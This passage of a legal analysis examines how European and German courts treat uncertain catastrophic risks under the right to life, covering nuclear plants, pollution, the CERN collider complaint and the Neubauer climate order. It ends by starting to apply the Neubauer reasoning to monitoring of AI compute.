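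Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court against that decision. The applicants therefore relied mainly on Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees access to a court in disputes over civil rights. Article 6 applies only if the outcome of the dispute is directly decisive for such a right, so the Court had to decide how closely the licence was connected to the applicants' physical safety. By twelve votes to eight, it held that the connection was too remote. The applicants had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, most importantly, imminent.

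Judge Pettiti and six colleagues replied that people should not have to prove a danger before a court would examine it. They quoted the applicants' argument that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to those living closest to the plant, which implied that officials were preparing for accidents that would affect these people first. Pettiti asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. He would have preferred a judgment that strengthened the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious threat.

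The European Court of Human Rights repeated the test in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a dispute over another plant, Beznau II. These applicants had a detailed report from the Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt, Germany. According to the institute, back-up components lacked physical separation and protection from fire, the emergency cooling was worse than in modern reactors, and the plant was more vulnerable to a plane crash. It concluded that Switzerland was accepting risks that other countries would no longer tolerate.

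There was also substantial evidence that the plant was safe. The Swiss nuclear inspectorate had reviewed its safety, and a probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often combinations of failures might lead to an accident, had found an accident unlikely. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited in 1995 and praised the plant's condition, while recommending improvements. The Court held, by twelve votes to five, that the Darmstadt report did not show a specific and imminent danger to the applicants. It noted that many of their arguments applied to nuclear power in general, and considered how to regulate nuclear power a policy decision for each state to make democratically. Swiss voters had rejected a phase-out in 1990.

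The five dissenting judges wrote that it is "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger" from inherently dangerous installations, because no one had foreseen past catastrophes. This is a serious objection to the test, since someone who must prove that a rare accident is imminent will usually get the proof too late to prevent it.

But neither case decided whether Switzerland had met its duty to protect life. In *Athanassoglou* the European Court of Human Rights said that the applicants had no arguable claim under Article 2 against the licensing decision, but again on the ground that the decision was too remote from their rights. Switzerland was also regulating its reactors. Beznau II had a time-limited licence with safety conditions, regular inspections and a programme to monitor the ageing of its parts, which is much of what paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız* later required.

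The evidence also differed. At Ümraniye the councils had challenged the experts' report on procedural grounds, without offering their own account of the methane. At Beznau specialist regulators had examined the same plant and disagreed with the applicants' experts. The Darmstadt institute had mainly shown that the reactor was less safe than newer ones, which is a good argument for improving it but does not show that an accident was developing.

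### Pollution: harm whose exact effects nobody had proved

The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive to uncertain evidence in *Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009). Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived 100 metres from a plant in Baia Mare, Romania, that used sodium cyanide to extract gold. An official impact study in 1993 had warned that a collapsing dyke or a leak could contaminate the water. It found no danger of poisoning as long as the operator followed the standards and no accident occurred, but stated that it could not assess the extent of the nuisance from the plant's dust and cyanide droplets. At public meetings in late 1999, residents asked how the process might affect their health and the environment. The records of the first meeting show no answers, and officials produced no impact study at the second.

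On 30 January 2000, about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped into the rivers, flowed through Hungary and Serbia, and reached the Black Sea. A task force set up at the request of the EU's environment commissioner found no direct proof of harm to people's health but left the long-term effects open. In its earlier decision to admit the case, the European Court of Human Rights recorded that a Romanian health official had cited a 2001 study that ruled out any causal link between the plant and diseases in the city.

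According to the ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009), the Court did not accept that the plant had caused the deterioration in health, but still found that Romania had breached its positive obligations under Article 8. The authorities had not sufficiently assessed the possible dangers, given the public access to the studies or stopped the plant after the accident. The Court referred twice to the precautionary principle.

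The Tătars therefore did not need medical proof to win. They could show that a hazardous process operated next to their home, an accident had happened, and the authorities had dealt poorly with what they knew. *Tătar* supports a duty to investigate an uncertain danger and to inform people about it. But the violation concerned private life and the home, and the spill had already shown that the danger was real.

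The European Court of Human Rights extended this approach to the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned the *Terra dei Fuochi* ("Land of Fires"), an area of ninety municipalities in Campania with about 2.9 million inhabitants, where criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste for decades. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. In 1996 a parliamentary commission cited a health report according to which cancer death rates had doubled in thirty-five municipalities, many of them later included in the area. The next year an informer told a second commission about the systematic burial of toxic waste, and the state kept his statements secret until 2013.

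Evidence of harm accumulated slowly. In 1998 the second commission called for research into whether the waste was linked to the rise in cancers, but in 2004 a prosecutor complained that there were still no epidemiological studies. A study in *The Lancet Oncology* later that year reported high rates of liver cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma in part of the area. One of its authors thought the data suggested the waste was a cause, and both agreed that the question needed urgent investigation. Statistics of this kind can show that a population is in danger without establishing why a particular person fell ill.

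According to the registry's summary, the Court found a sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk, and held that scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on an applicant's health did not release Italy from its duty to protect. Some applicants were unsuccessful because they could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the affected municipalities. For the others, living there was enough to bring them within Article 2, without proof that the waste had caused a particular illness. The result is sensible because Italy could otherwise have benefited from its own delay in commissioning research.

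Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous on Article 2. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) calls the case the Court's first finding of an Article 2 violation over environmental pollution. Blackstone Chambers more cautiously calls it one of the first. *Öneryıldız* also concerned waste, but the people in that case died in an explosion, not from exposure to pollutants.

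The failings in Campania resembled those in Ümraniye but were on a larger scale. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life* lists slow decontamination, inadequate criminal penalties, insufficient health screening and a lack of public information. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to take corrective action. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), Italy should draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring body and create a public information platform.

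*Cannavacciuolo* relaxed the proof required to link a danger to the harm one person suffered, but applicants still had to show that the danger existed. Nobody doubted that people were dumping and burning toxic waste in Campania, and the open question was how this had affected each resident's health. The Swiss applicants, by contrast, could not show that a serious accident would ever happen. A government that invokes precaution against an unprecedented catastrophe is closer to their position, but it faces a different test. The Swiss applicants failed because they had to show an imminent personal danger to get into court, whereas a government defending a safety law has to show that its precautions are proportionate.

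## The Large Hadron Collider complaint: a German court on a feared end of the world

A German complaint alleged that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Most experts denied that this danger existed, whereas everyone agreed that the radioactive material in the Swiss reactor case was deadly. Three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) turned the complaint down on 18 February 2010 (case 2 BvR 2502/08). They also set out what the German state owes people when someone warns of such a danger.

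### The complaint against CERN

The collider belongs to CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, which had twenty member states at the time, including Germany. It accelerates two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and collides them. It had started at energies of about 2 tera-electronvolts, and CERN planned to reach 14. Under one theory of gravity physicists were discussing, collisions at energies no laboratory had yet reached might produce miniature black holes. These could in principle pull in the matter around them and keep growing.

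The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She thought that in the worst case the planet might have less than five years left. In 2008 she asked an administrative court in Cologne to order the German government to use its means under international law to limit the collider's energy to a level that older accelerators had reached. In practice Germany would have had to seek a decision from CERN's council, where the member states' delegates usually vote by simple majority.

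Physicists had several reasons for thinking the collider safe. It might not have enough energy to make black holes at all. If it did make them, they should evaporate at once, according to Stephen Hawking's theory of black hole radiation. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing any harm. CERN sums up this argument in *Safety of the LHC*: "Whatever the LHC will do, Nature has already done many times over". And white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, could not exist if such black holes were able to destroy celestial bodies. In a safety assessment for CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered black holes and other hypothetical objects and found no risk.

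The Cologne court refused the request, and so did the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia. The judges did not consider the danger probable enough and saw no sign that the government had left a relevant scenario out of its assessment. The woman then complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany had violated her right to life and physical integrity under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. She argued that the government had to intervene as long as nobody had disproved the warning empirically.

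She won one preliminary point. The Constitutional Court normally expects people to finish their case in the lower courts first, but she had only sought an interim order. The judges made an exception because CERN was already restarting the machine and a final judgment would probably come too late. They noted that she would lose her rights for good if her fear came true.

### A lenient test for the result, a stricter one for the inquiry

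Under paragraph 11 of the decision, the duty to protect requires the state to shield human life from danger, and especially from unlawful attacks by third parties. The Bundesverfassungsgericht finds a breach only if the authorities:

- took no protective measures at all;
- took measures that were wholly unsuitable or completely inadequate to achieve the required protection; or
- fell considerably short of that protection.

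Paragraph 15, which describes what a complainant has to show, leaves out the last of these, which sounds the easiest to prove. It also adds that the failure must be obvious. A government with a serious scheme of protection will therefore nearly always pass this test.

The test is lenient because the Court leaves the choice of means to elected bodies, and the legislature does not have to find the best possible scheme. In *Schranken der Forschungsfreiheit und staatliche Schutzpflichten*, a 2013 statement to the German Ethics Council about research on bird flu viruses, the Freiburg law professor Thomas Würtenberger stresses that this latitude exists in principle even where life and health are at stake.

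The judges are stricter about how the authorities reach their decision. According to paragraph 11, officials who rely on uncertain forecasts bear a heightened responsibility, particularly in areas that science has not yet explored. They have to gather the broadest possible information and assess the risk as rationally as they can. The duty to protect life does not oblige courts to help an unproven theory prevail where reliable knowledge is lacking. So a government may choose how to respond to an uncertain danger, but it has to investigate the danger first.

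### How much doubt triggers the duty

In paragraph 12, the judges accept that even a danger derived only from theory may, exceptionally, count as an interference with the right to life. They add that the probability needed to trigger the state's duty to protect life falls as the possible harm grows. For severe harm to many people, it is enough in principle that the authorities can recognise beforehand a tendency for the harm to occur. If a scientific project might cause harm of "apocalyptic" proportions, the state of science and technology must practically exclude that outcome.

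The word "practically" keeps this from becoming a demand for certainty. Paragraph 13 explains how much doubt matters:

| State of knowledge | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| On scientific premises that currently count as secure, people can reasonably doubt whether harm will occur | Make every effort to recognise possible dangers as early as possible, so that it can counter them |
| The harm would be catastrophic or apocalyptic, and there is a comprehensible possibility of it that scientists are discussing or that experts cannot fully exclude | Take suitable precautions, or desist if the state itself takes part in the risky conduct |
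| Someone points only to a hypothetical chain of events that lies beyond such reasonable doubts | Nothing more, because this is residual risk |

Residual risk exists because human knowledge has limits. Nobody can rule out every future accident with absolute certainty, and a society that relies on science and technology cannot escape the remaining uncertainty, so every citizen has to bear it.

The obligation to desist is unusual because it requires one particular response. It could matter for a government that funds or runs a dangerous project itself. The judges did not decide whether Germany's membership of CERN counted as taking part, because they found no danger of the kind required.

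In paragraph 14 the judges apply these rules to research, which the Basic Law also protects. The state may accept residual risks when it supports research, because large experiments at the edge of knowledge can always produce surprises. But the authorities must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and obtain an expert analysis of the risk. The judges warn against making these requirements so demanding that they stifle research.

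The line between the second and third rows of the table is hard to draw. Harm that "experts cannot fully exclude" sounds much like harm that nobody can exclude with absolute certainty, but only the first requires precautions. Scientists were also discussing a theory under which the collider might create black holes. The distinction therefore depends largely on the word "comprehensible" (*nachvollziehbar*). Other people must be able to follow, step by step, how the experiment would lead to the harm, and the complaint failed because it did not meet this requirement.

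### The Kalkar reactor

Most of these ideas come from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was a fast breeder, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The state's higher administrative court, which later rejected the collider complaint, was alarmed by the implications of producing and recycling plutonium. It thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for fast breeders, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid.

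The Constitutional Court upheld the Act, which allowed the authorities to license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges compared this with two weaker standards. A law that refers to "generally recognized technical rules" lets officials follow the majority of practitioners, who may lag behind new developments. A law that refers to the "state of the art" does not require general recognition, but it makes the relevant facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act was stricter than both because it required safety measures to keep pace with science. The Court approved of this open wording as a "dynamic" protection of fundamental rights, because rigid rules would soon have become outdated. The judges in the collider case applied a very similar standard when they required that apocalyptic harm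 be ruled out according to the state of science and technology.

The Federal Constitutional Court also held in *Kalkar* that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that it must be lower the more serious the consequences would be. It derived this requirement from the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act. The collider judges turned it into a general rule about the right to life, which would apply even where parliament had passed no such law. Residual risk has a similar history. The Act allowed the authorities to license a reactor even if they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty, and the *Kalkar* judges considered this unavoidable given the limits of human knowledge.

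The duty to recognise dangers early arose in a case about fast breeder reactors, where the Constitutional Court was discussing political and social consequences. The lower court had feared that industrial use of the reactors might lead to dangerous constraints and threaten individual freedoms. The Constitutional Court replied that "Only the future will show" whether the technology was useful or harmful. Political bodies had to take responsibility for that decision, and judges had no legal criteria for replacing it with their own. But where reasonable doubt was possible, every state organ had to try to recognise dangers in time, and new developments might oblige parliament to reconsider. The collider judges applied the same formula to physical destruction.

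### Why the complaint still failed

The woman's complaint failed because she had not given a coherent account of how the harm she feared could happen, not because that harm was too small or too distant. According to paragraph 21, even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their theoretical models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most of the scientists who had studied the question ruled out those premises and even regarded the scenarios as refuted. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a disaster was possible at all, not just about the size of the risk.

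The judges also examined her own additions to the theory. She criticised a theorem on which the collider's safety did not depend. This was presumably Hawking's, since the argument from cosmic rays would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. She also named an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity as possible sources of danger, but by her own account nobody had published these ideas or worked them out even in outline.

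Paragraph 24 sets a minimum standard for reasonable doubt in an advanced science. Someone who raises a warning has to engage with the counter-examples and argue at an adequate professional level. The assumptions supporting the warning may not contradict the field's established knowledge. General distrust of physical laws is not enough, and paragraph 25 also rules out a chain of events that was invented for the occasion and that nobody can test independently. The complainant had argued in a circle, because she inferred that the experiment was dangerous from the disasters she thought it might cause. If such arguments were sufficient, the judges wrote, people could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

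Paragraph 26 addresses her best remaining argument, that the destruction of the Earth is so terrible that a weak warning should suffice. The judges answered that the size of a possible harm obliges the state to act only if the warning has substance. They distinguished the nuclear cases on the same point, because everyone in those cases agreed that reactors contained lethal radioactivity and the dispute was about whether technology could control it, whereas the government denied that there was anything to control at CERN. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the Court as finding the woman "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

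### Who must show what

The complainant wanted the state to disprove the danger, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht placed part of the burden on her. The state must investigate, consult experts and consider every tenable scientific view, though it need not follow each one. A person who wants a court to order more must first present a conclusive (*schlüssig*) case, which in German procedure means that the facts alleged would justify the claim if they were true. The complainant therefore had to explain how the collider could destroy the Earth, though she did not have to prove that it probably would.

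The sliding scale needs some requirement of this kind to work. Nearly seven billion people were alive in 2010, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would equal about seven expected deaths. Anyone who simply multiplied harm by probability could derive a duty to act from almost any story with a big enough disaster. The probability would also be arbitrary, because no one can say whether an unexplained danger has a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion. The judges asked for a mechanism first, which limited the scale to dangers that people can reason about.

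The requirement favours established theory, but a new technology may be dangerous precisely because established theory is incomplete. An outsider will also struggle to argue at the level of professional physicists. The state's own duty to investigate should make up for this, but under paragraph 15, isolated warnings do not heighten that duty. A lone critic who is right may therefore have no legal way to make the government look more closely. A warning shared by many leading experts would be hard to dismiss as isolated, and a number of leading experts do share a warning about AI.

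In the collider case this gap mattered little, because scientists had examined the risk closely. According to CERN, a group of independent scientists studied the question in 2003, CERN's safety group updated the analysis in 2008, and a committee of external scientists endorsed the update. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008), a paper for the German parliament's research service, also discussed the fear of black holes. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 assessment worked in CERN's own theory division, and the judges did not discuss their independence, but the argument from cosmic rays rests on observations of nature that physicists outside CERN could check.

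German law was still more open to the complaint than the European Court of Human Rights' approach to nuclear power would have been. That court had required people living near reactors to show a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves. The German judges did not require the danger to be imminent, and did not count it against the complainant that everyone else on Earth faced the same danger. *Der Weltuntergang juristisch*, a report in a German physics magazine, mentions that opponents of the collider also turned to the European Court.

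### Why the judges deferred to the government

Under paragraphs 19 to 22, the executive assesses scientific risk and the courts check how it did so. Judges cannot settle a scientific controversy themselves. If they could overrule the government because a theory had not been refuted, they would take over its responsibilities, and physicists could hardly run any experiments, because nuclear physics is always full of controversy. The government may therefore rely on knowledge that currently counts as proven, even though later discoveries may correct it.

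*Kalkar* also influenced the collider case. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court cited *Kalkar* when it limited judicial review of the licence for a nuclear plant at Wyhl, and the collider judges cited the Wyhl judgment. A court letter in a brief published by the doctors' organisation IPPNW shows this connection.

But this deference fits *Kalkar* better than it fits a possible end of the world. In 1978 the Court could leave the decision to politicians partly because parliament could change course if the technology turned out badly. Parliament cannot reconsider a mistake that destroys the Earth, and voters cannot punish anyone for it. The government was also not a neutral assessor, since Germany helped run and fund CERN. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports on an American lawyer who believes that courts must halt such experiments if necessary.

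Judges could take these concerns seriously without deciding questions of physics by asking whether the assessors had a stake in the result, whether the safety case depended on a single theory, and whether the government had answered the critics. Paragraph 14 leaves some room for this, because courts defer only once the competent bodies have carried out the expert assessment responsibly. The decision would have been more convincing if the judges had tested CERN's evidence in this way, though the result would probably have been the same.

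Deference also works differently when the state decides to act. Suppose the government had believed the minority and passed a law against high-energy experiments in Germany. Physicists would have complained that the law violated their freedom of research, and the court would have had to decide whether the state had restricted them too much. Würtenberger calls this situation "protection through interference". He thinks a concrete danger and a remote risk differ only in probability, but he demands firm evidence for substantial restrictions on research. Vague signs of a terrorist threat would not justify a ban on bird flu research, particularly as that research may save lives and would probably move to countries with weaker safety rules.

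Würtenberger's position is hard to reconcile with the sliding scale if both apply to the same measure, because a state cannot have a duty to impose a restriction that the constitution forbids. The conflict largely disappears if weak evidence of a catastrophe obliges the state only to take mild precautions, such as collecting information and commissioning expert analysis, and if heavier restrictions require stronger evidence. Würtenberger adds that once there are concrete signs of danger, the gap between what the state may do and what it must do becomes very narrow.

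### How much authority the decision has

A chamber of three judges, which filters complaints, made the decision, rather than one of the Court's two senates of eight. The chamber refused to admit the complaint because earlier rulings had already settled the law, so it raised no question of fundamental importance. Such a refusal does not bind other courts the way a senate's judgment does. The remarks about apocalyptic harm were also unnecessary to the result, because the complainant had not shown that any danger existed.

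The claim that the law was settled is only partly convincing. *Kalkar* contains the main ideas, but there the Court was interpreting a nuclear licensing statute and did not face a disputed threat to the whole planet. The chamber went further when it spoke of apocalyptic harm and a duty to desist. These additions carry less authority because the chamber saw itself as applying existing law.

Still, the chamber explained its refusal at length, though it could have refused the complaint without giving reasons, and German scholars have since relied on its standard when writing about dangerous viruses. A later ruling also supports the outcome. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a court in North Rhine-Westphalia found that CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 ruled out a hazard according to the state of science.

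In paragraph 27 the chamber left open whether the duty to protect applies at all when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. A later judgment gives a little guidance on dangers that cross borders. On 15 July 2025, in a case about American drone attacks abroad that used the Ramstein air base, the Constitutional Court recognised a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even in matters with a foreign element. The case note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026) explains that this mandate can become a concrete duty under certain conditions. In that case, however, the danger started in Germany and threatened people abroad, whereas the collider was abroad and the complaint concerned a German citizen's own life.

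A government or a citizen who wants to rely on the sliding scale would therefore do better to begin with *Kalkar*, because a full senate of the Federal Constitutional Court decided it and the Court still uses it. The Court's climate order cited *Kalkar* as the foundation of "dynamic fundamental rights protection" (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021).

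## Neubauer: protecting future freedom by acting early

The climate order arose from four complaints against Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The complainants included ten German minors, nine people living on German islands or near the coast, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal. Lawyers usually call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, and limited the yearly emissions of each sector of the economy until then. The complainants considered this far too lenient.

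The complainants relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life, health and property. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), eight judges unanimously rejected that claim but upheld the claim that the Federal Climate Change Act endangered the complainants' future freedom.

### The failed claim about life and health

The Court accepted that the duty to protect covers climate change. Germany produces about 2% of the world's CO2 emissions and cannot stop global warming alone, but it must cut its own emissions and work for international solutions. The duty can also extend to future generations, although people not yet born have no enforceable rights.

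The judges also cited the collider decision and wrote that fundamental rights already oblige the state to protect people against environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". A full senate has therefore adopted the chamber's phrase, though only in passing. The senate found no breach of this obligation because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and set concrete targets.

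The Court then applied the lenient test it had used in the collider case. A plan that did not aim at climate neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable, and one that relied only on adaptation, such as flood defences, would have been completely inadequate, but the Act had neither flaw. The complainants argued that it still fell significantly short because it was based on the Paris target of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, rather than on a strict limit of 1.5°C. The judges replied that science can describe the consequences of each limit, but that choosing between them is a value judgment. They added that even if the Act's targets led to 2°C, adaptation might keep the risks to health in Germany acceptable.

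Two studies had predicted that the government's measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2% by 2030. The Court did not count this against the state either, because there was still time to make up the difference.

The Court did not decide whether Germany owed any duty to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. Germany cannot build dykes or resettle villages there, so the Court saw no way to judge whether Germany's emission cuts and possible adaptation measures together fell significantly short of the protection required. This reasoning is unsatisfying, because people whom Germany cannot help to adapt depend even more on its emission cuts. The Court's reliance on adaptation also made the claim very hard for people in Germany to win, because a government can usually say that it will adapt later.

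### The carbon budget

The claim about freedom depended on a calculation of how much CO2 people could still emit. Global warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit corresponds to a remaining emissions budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, had estimated that the global budget from 2018 was 420 gigatonnes for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of limiting it to 2°C.

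The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, worked out a national budget from these figures. It chose a limit of 1.75°C, again with a 67% chance of success, and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. The judges compared the result with what the Act allowed:

| | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| Germany's remaining CO2 budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Greenhouse gases the Act allowed up to 2030, in CO2 equivalent | about 7 |
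| CO2 in that amount, at 88% | about 6.2 |
| CO2 budget left after 2030 | about 0.5 |

The Court used rounder numbers: "a good 6 gigatonnes" emitted and less than 1 gigatonne left. It estimated that the remainder would barely last another year, because Germany would still be emitting 45% of its 1990 level in 2030. The Act's figures also left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

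The budget was very uncertain. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could alone raise or lower the global budget by 400 gigatonnes. Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its 6.7-gigatonne budget. Other countries could also argue for a different way of sharing the burden. The Court therefore refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact legal limit. But it noted that the true figure could just as well be lower, and held in paragraph 229 that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm.

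### How a lenient law can restrict freedom

A complaint about freedom normally requires the state to restrict someone. The emission allowances did the opposite, since they let people go on emitting CO2. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless found that they had an advance interference-like effect (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*), its term for a present law that makes severe restrictions of freedom later unavoidable. The reasoning has four steps:

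1. No one can yet remove CO2 from the atmosphere on a large scale, so emissions use up the budget for good.
2. The constitution does not let the state stand by while warming continues indefinitely. As the budget runs out, the state has to restrict activities that cause emissions, which means almost everything people do.
3. By allowing large emissions until 2030, the Act determined how much of the budget, and how much time, would remain.
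4. The less time remains, the harsher the restrictions will be, because alternatives will not be ready.

The Court used transport as its example for the last step. Banning vehicles that emit CO2 takes away little freedom if a CO2-free transport system already exists, but a great deal if it does not. Measures that parliament avoids now out of respect for freedom would later restrict the same freedoms "with far greater severity". The complainants could sue before any of this happened, because a complaint made afterwards might be futile.

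The second step relies on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which requires the state to preserve the environment that life depends on, partly for the sake of people not yet born. The Court read this as a duty to take climate action and aim for climate neutrality. The duty does not automatically override other interests, but it gains weight as climate change gets worse. Parliament had based the Act on the Paris target, and the judges held that this target would remain the constitutional standard until parliament openly chose another. They argued that politicians should be bound in this way because election cycles favour short-term concerns and future generations have no voice in today's politics.

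Individuals cannot bring a constitutional complaint under Article 20a alone, but a law that endangers their freedom must comply with it and be proportionate. The court found that the Act complied with Article 20a, because the budget was too uncertain to prove that Germany would exceed it, but that the Act was not proportionate. Under paragraph 192, one generation may not use up most of the budget while making mild cuts if the next would then face drastic ones. Because of the same uncertainty, the judges could not tell whether the later burdens would be unacceptable, but they considered the risk serious enough that parliament had to reduce it now.

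### What parliament had to change

The Court left the 2030 target unchanged but gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate the years after 2030. The Act had only required the government to set further yearly emission amounts once, in 2025, by ordinance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that this might leave too little time to act, and that nothing ensured the plan would extend far enough ahead. People and companies needed to know early which products and habits would have to change.

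Parliament also had to set the size of the yearly amounts itself, or at least give the government detailed criteria. Approving a government ordinance was not enough, because a legislative debate exposes such decisions to the opposition and the public. Within months parliament went further than the Court had required, raising the target for 2030 to 65%, adding a target of 88% for 2040 and moving the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

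### Criticism of the order

Many German lawyers welcomed the result but doubted the reasoning. Jahn (2022) agrees with the outcome and sees no threat to democratic self-government in the Court's use of international climate law, but criticises the doctrinal reasoning. Calliess asked in the title of a 2021 article whether the Court had turned Article 20a into an individual right, which would be a large step because the constitution deliberately gives individuals no such right. The Court could reply that complainants still have to show a threat to their own freedom. It turned away two environmental associations that had sued as "advocates of nature", and it rejected the freedom claim of the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal because German restrictions would never apply to them.

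Another objection is that the future restrictions are speculative, because a later parliament might decide not to impose them. The Court answered that the constitution would require them. This answer is only partly convincing, because the Court also said that climate action has no absolute priority and that fundamental rights will still protect people against unreasonable burdens in the future. The restrictions are likely, and the law favours them, but "unavoidable" is too strong a word.

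The complainants in Neubauer lost on the argument that the state had failed to protect them from floods and heatwaves, but won on the argument that they might later have to give up freedoms such as driving. The outcomes differed because courts review positive obligations more leniently than negative ones. The judges treated lenient emissions targets as an advance restriction on freedom, so the stricter test applied.

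### Later cases

The Court has been reluctant to extend the idea. In January 2022 it turned down complaints that several German states had inadequate climate laws, because the national Act had not given each state its own emissions budget. Later that year it turned down a complaint about the lack of a general speed limit on motorways, because the complainants had not adequately explained why transport in particular had to contribute more.

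On 26 January 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined a complaint from a student who had to pay into the statutory pension scheme but could not expect benefits of equal value later. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) ("No intertemporal safeguarding of freedom for the welfare state") reports that the Court used the decision to clarify the doctrine from the climate order. Unfair burdens on the young are evidently not enough for the doctrine to apply.

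The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) describes in *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026) how the Neubauer order still limits climate legislation. Parliament must consider future freedom, take care when the science is uncertain, and keep the law up to date with new findings. If it changes its basic climate goal, it must do so openly, and it needs a good reason to weaken the goal.

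The biggest test of these limits concerns a 2024 amendment that loosened the Act's rules on correcting missed targets. Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024) describes one complaint against the amendment, which has more than 54,000 co-complainants. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), a law firm representing complainants, told the Court in March 2026 that a judgment declaring the government's 2023 climate programme unlawful had had no effect. The firm was still filing arguments in July.

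SFV (2026), a solar energy association behind another complaint, cites the government's expert council, which expects Germany to exceed its total emissions allowance for 2021 to 2030 by about 60 to 100 million tonnes. Under the amended Act, this does not immediately oblige the government to adopt new measures, because the council has to find an excess two years in a row.

Two further complaints followed in the autumn. Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reports that four young tenants and the organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe are challenging a new buildings law because it allows fossil-fuel heating for decades. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026), the environmental group BUND and others filed a complaint in November against three laws. BUND also invokes freedom rights against a carbon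 capture law that it says would prolong the use of fossil fuels.

### The same argument for AI

*Neubauer* suggests a similar argument for compute monitoring. Training the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few data centres have that many. But researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, so the computing power needed for any given capability falls. Suppose one such capability is guiding an amateur through making a lethal virus. While only a few companies can train such a system, the state can monitor those companies. Once a university department or a private person can train one, the state would have to monitor far more people to keep the same control. Light monitoring of a few companies now might therefore spare many people heavy surveillance later.

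Others have already made parts of this argument. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers technologies that would let small groups cause mass destruction, and thinks that preventing this might require surveillance of practically everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), argue that the biggest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, so governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare. Neither work discusses German constitutional law, and Pilz and colleagues are more concerned with preparing for danger than with avoiding surveillance.

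The complainants in *Neubauer* used the argument to attack a law for restricting too little, whereas a government would use it to defend a restriction. It could say that monitoring protects freedom as well as life, so judges should weigh a small loss of freedom now against a larger one later. This would help if its evidence of a threat to life was disputed, though it would still need some evidence that the capability was dangerous.

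### A worked example

How quickly the number of people to monitor would grow depends on algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months.

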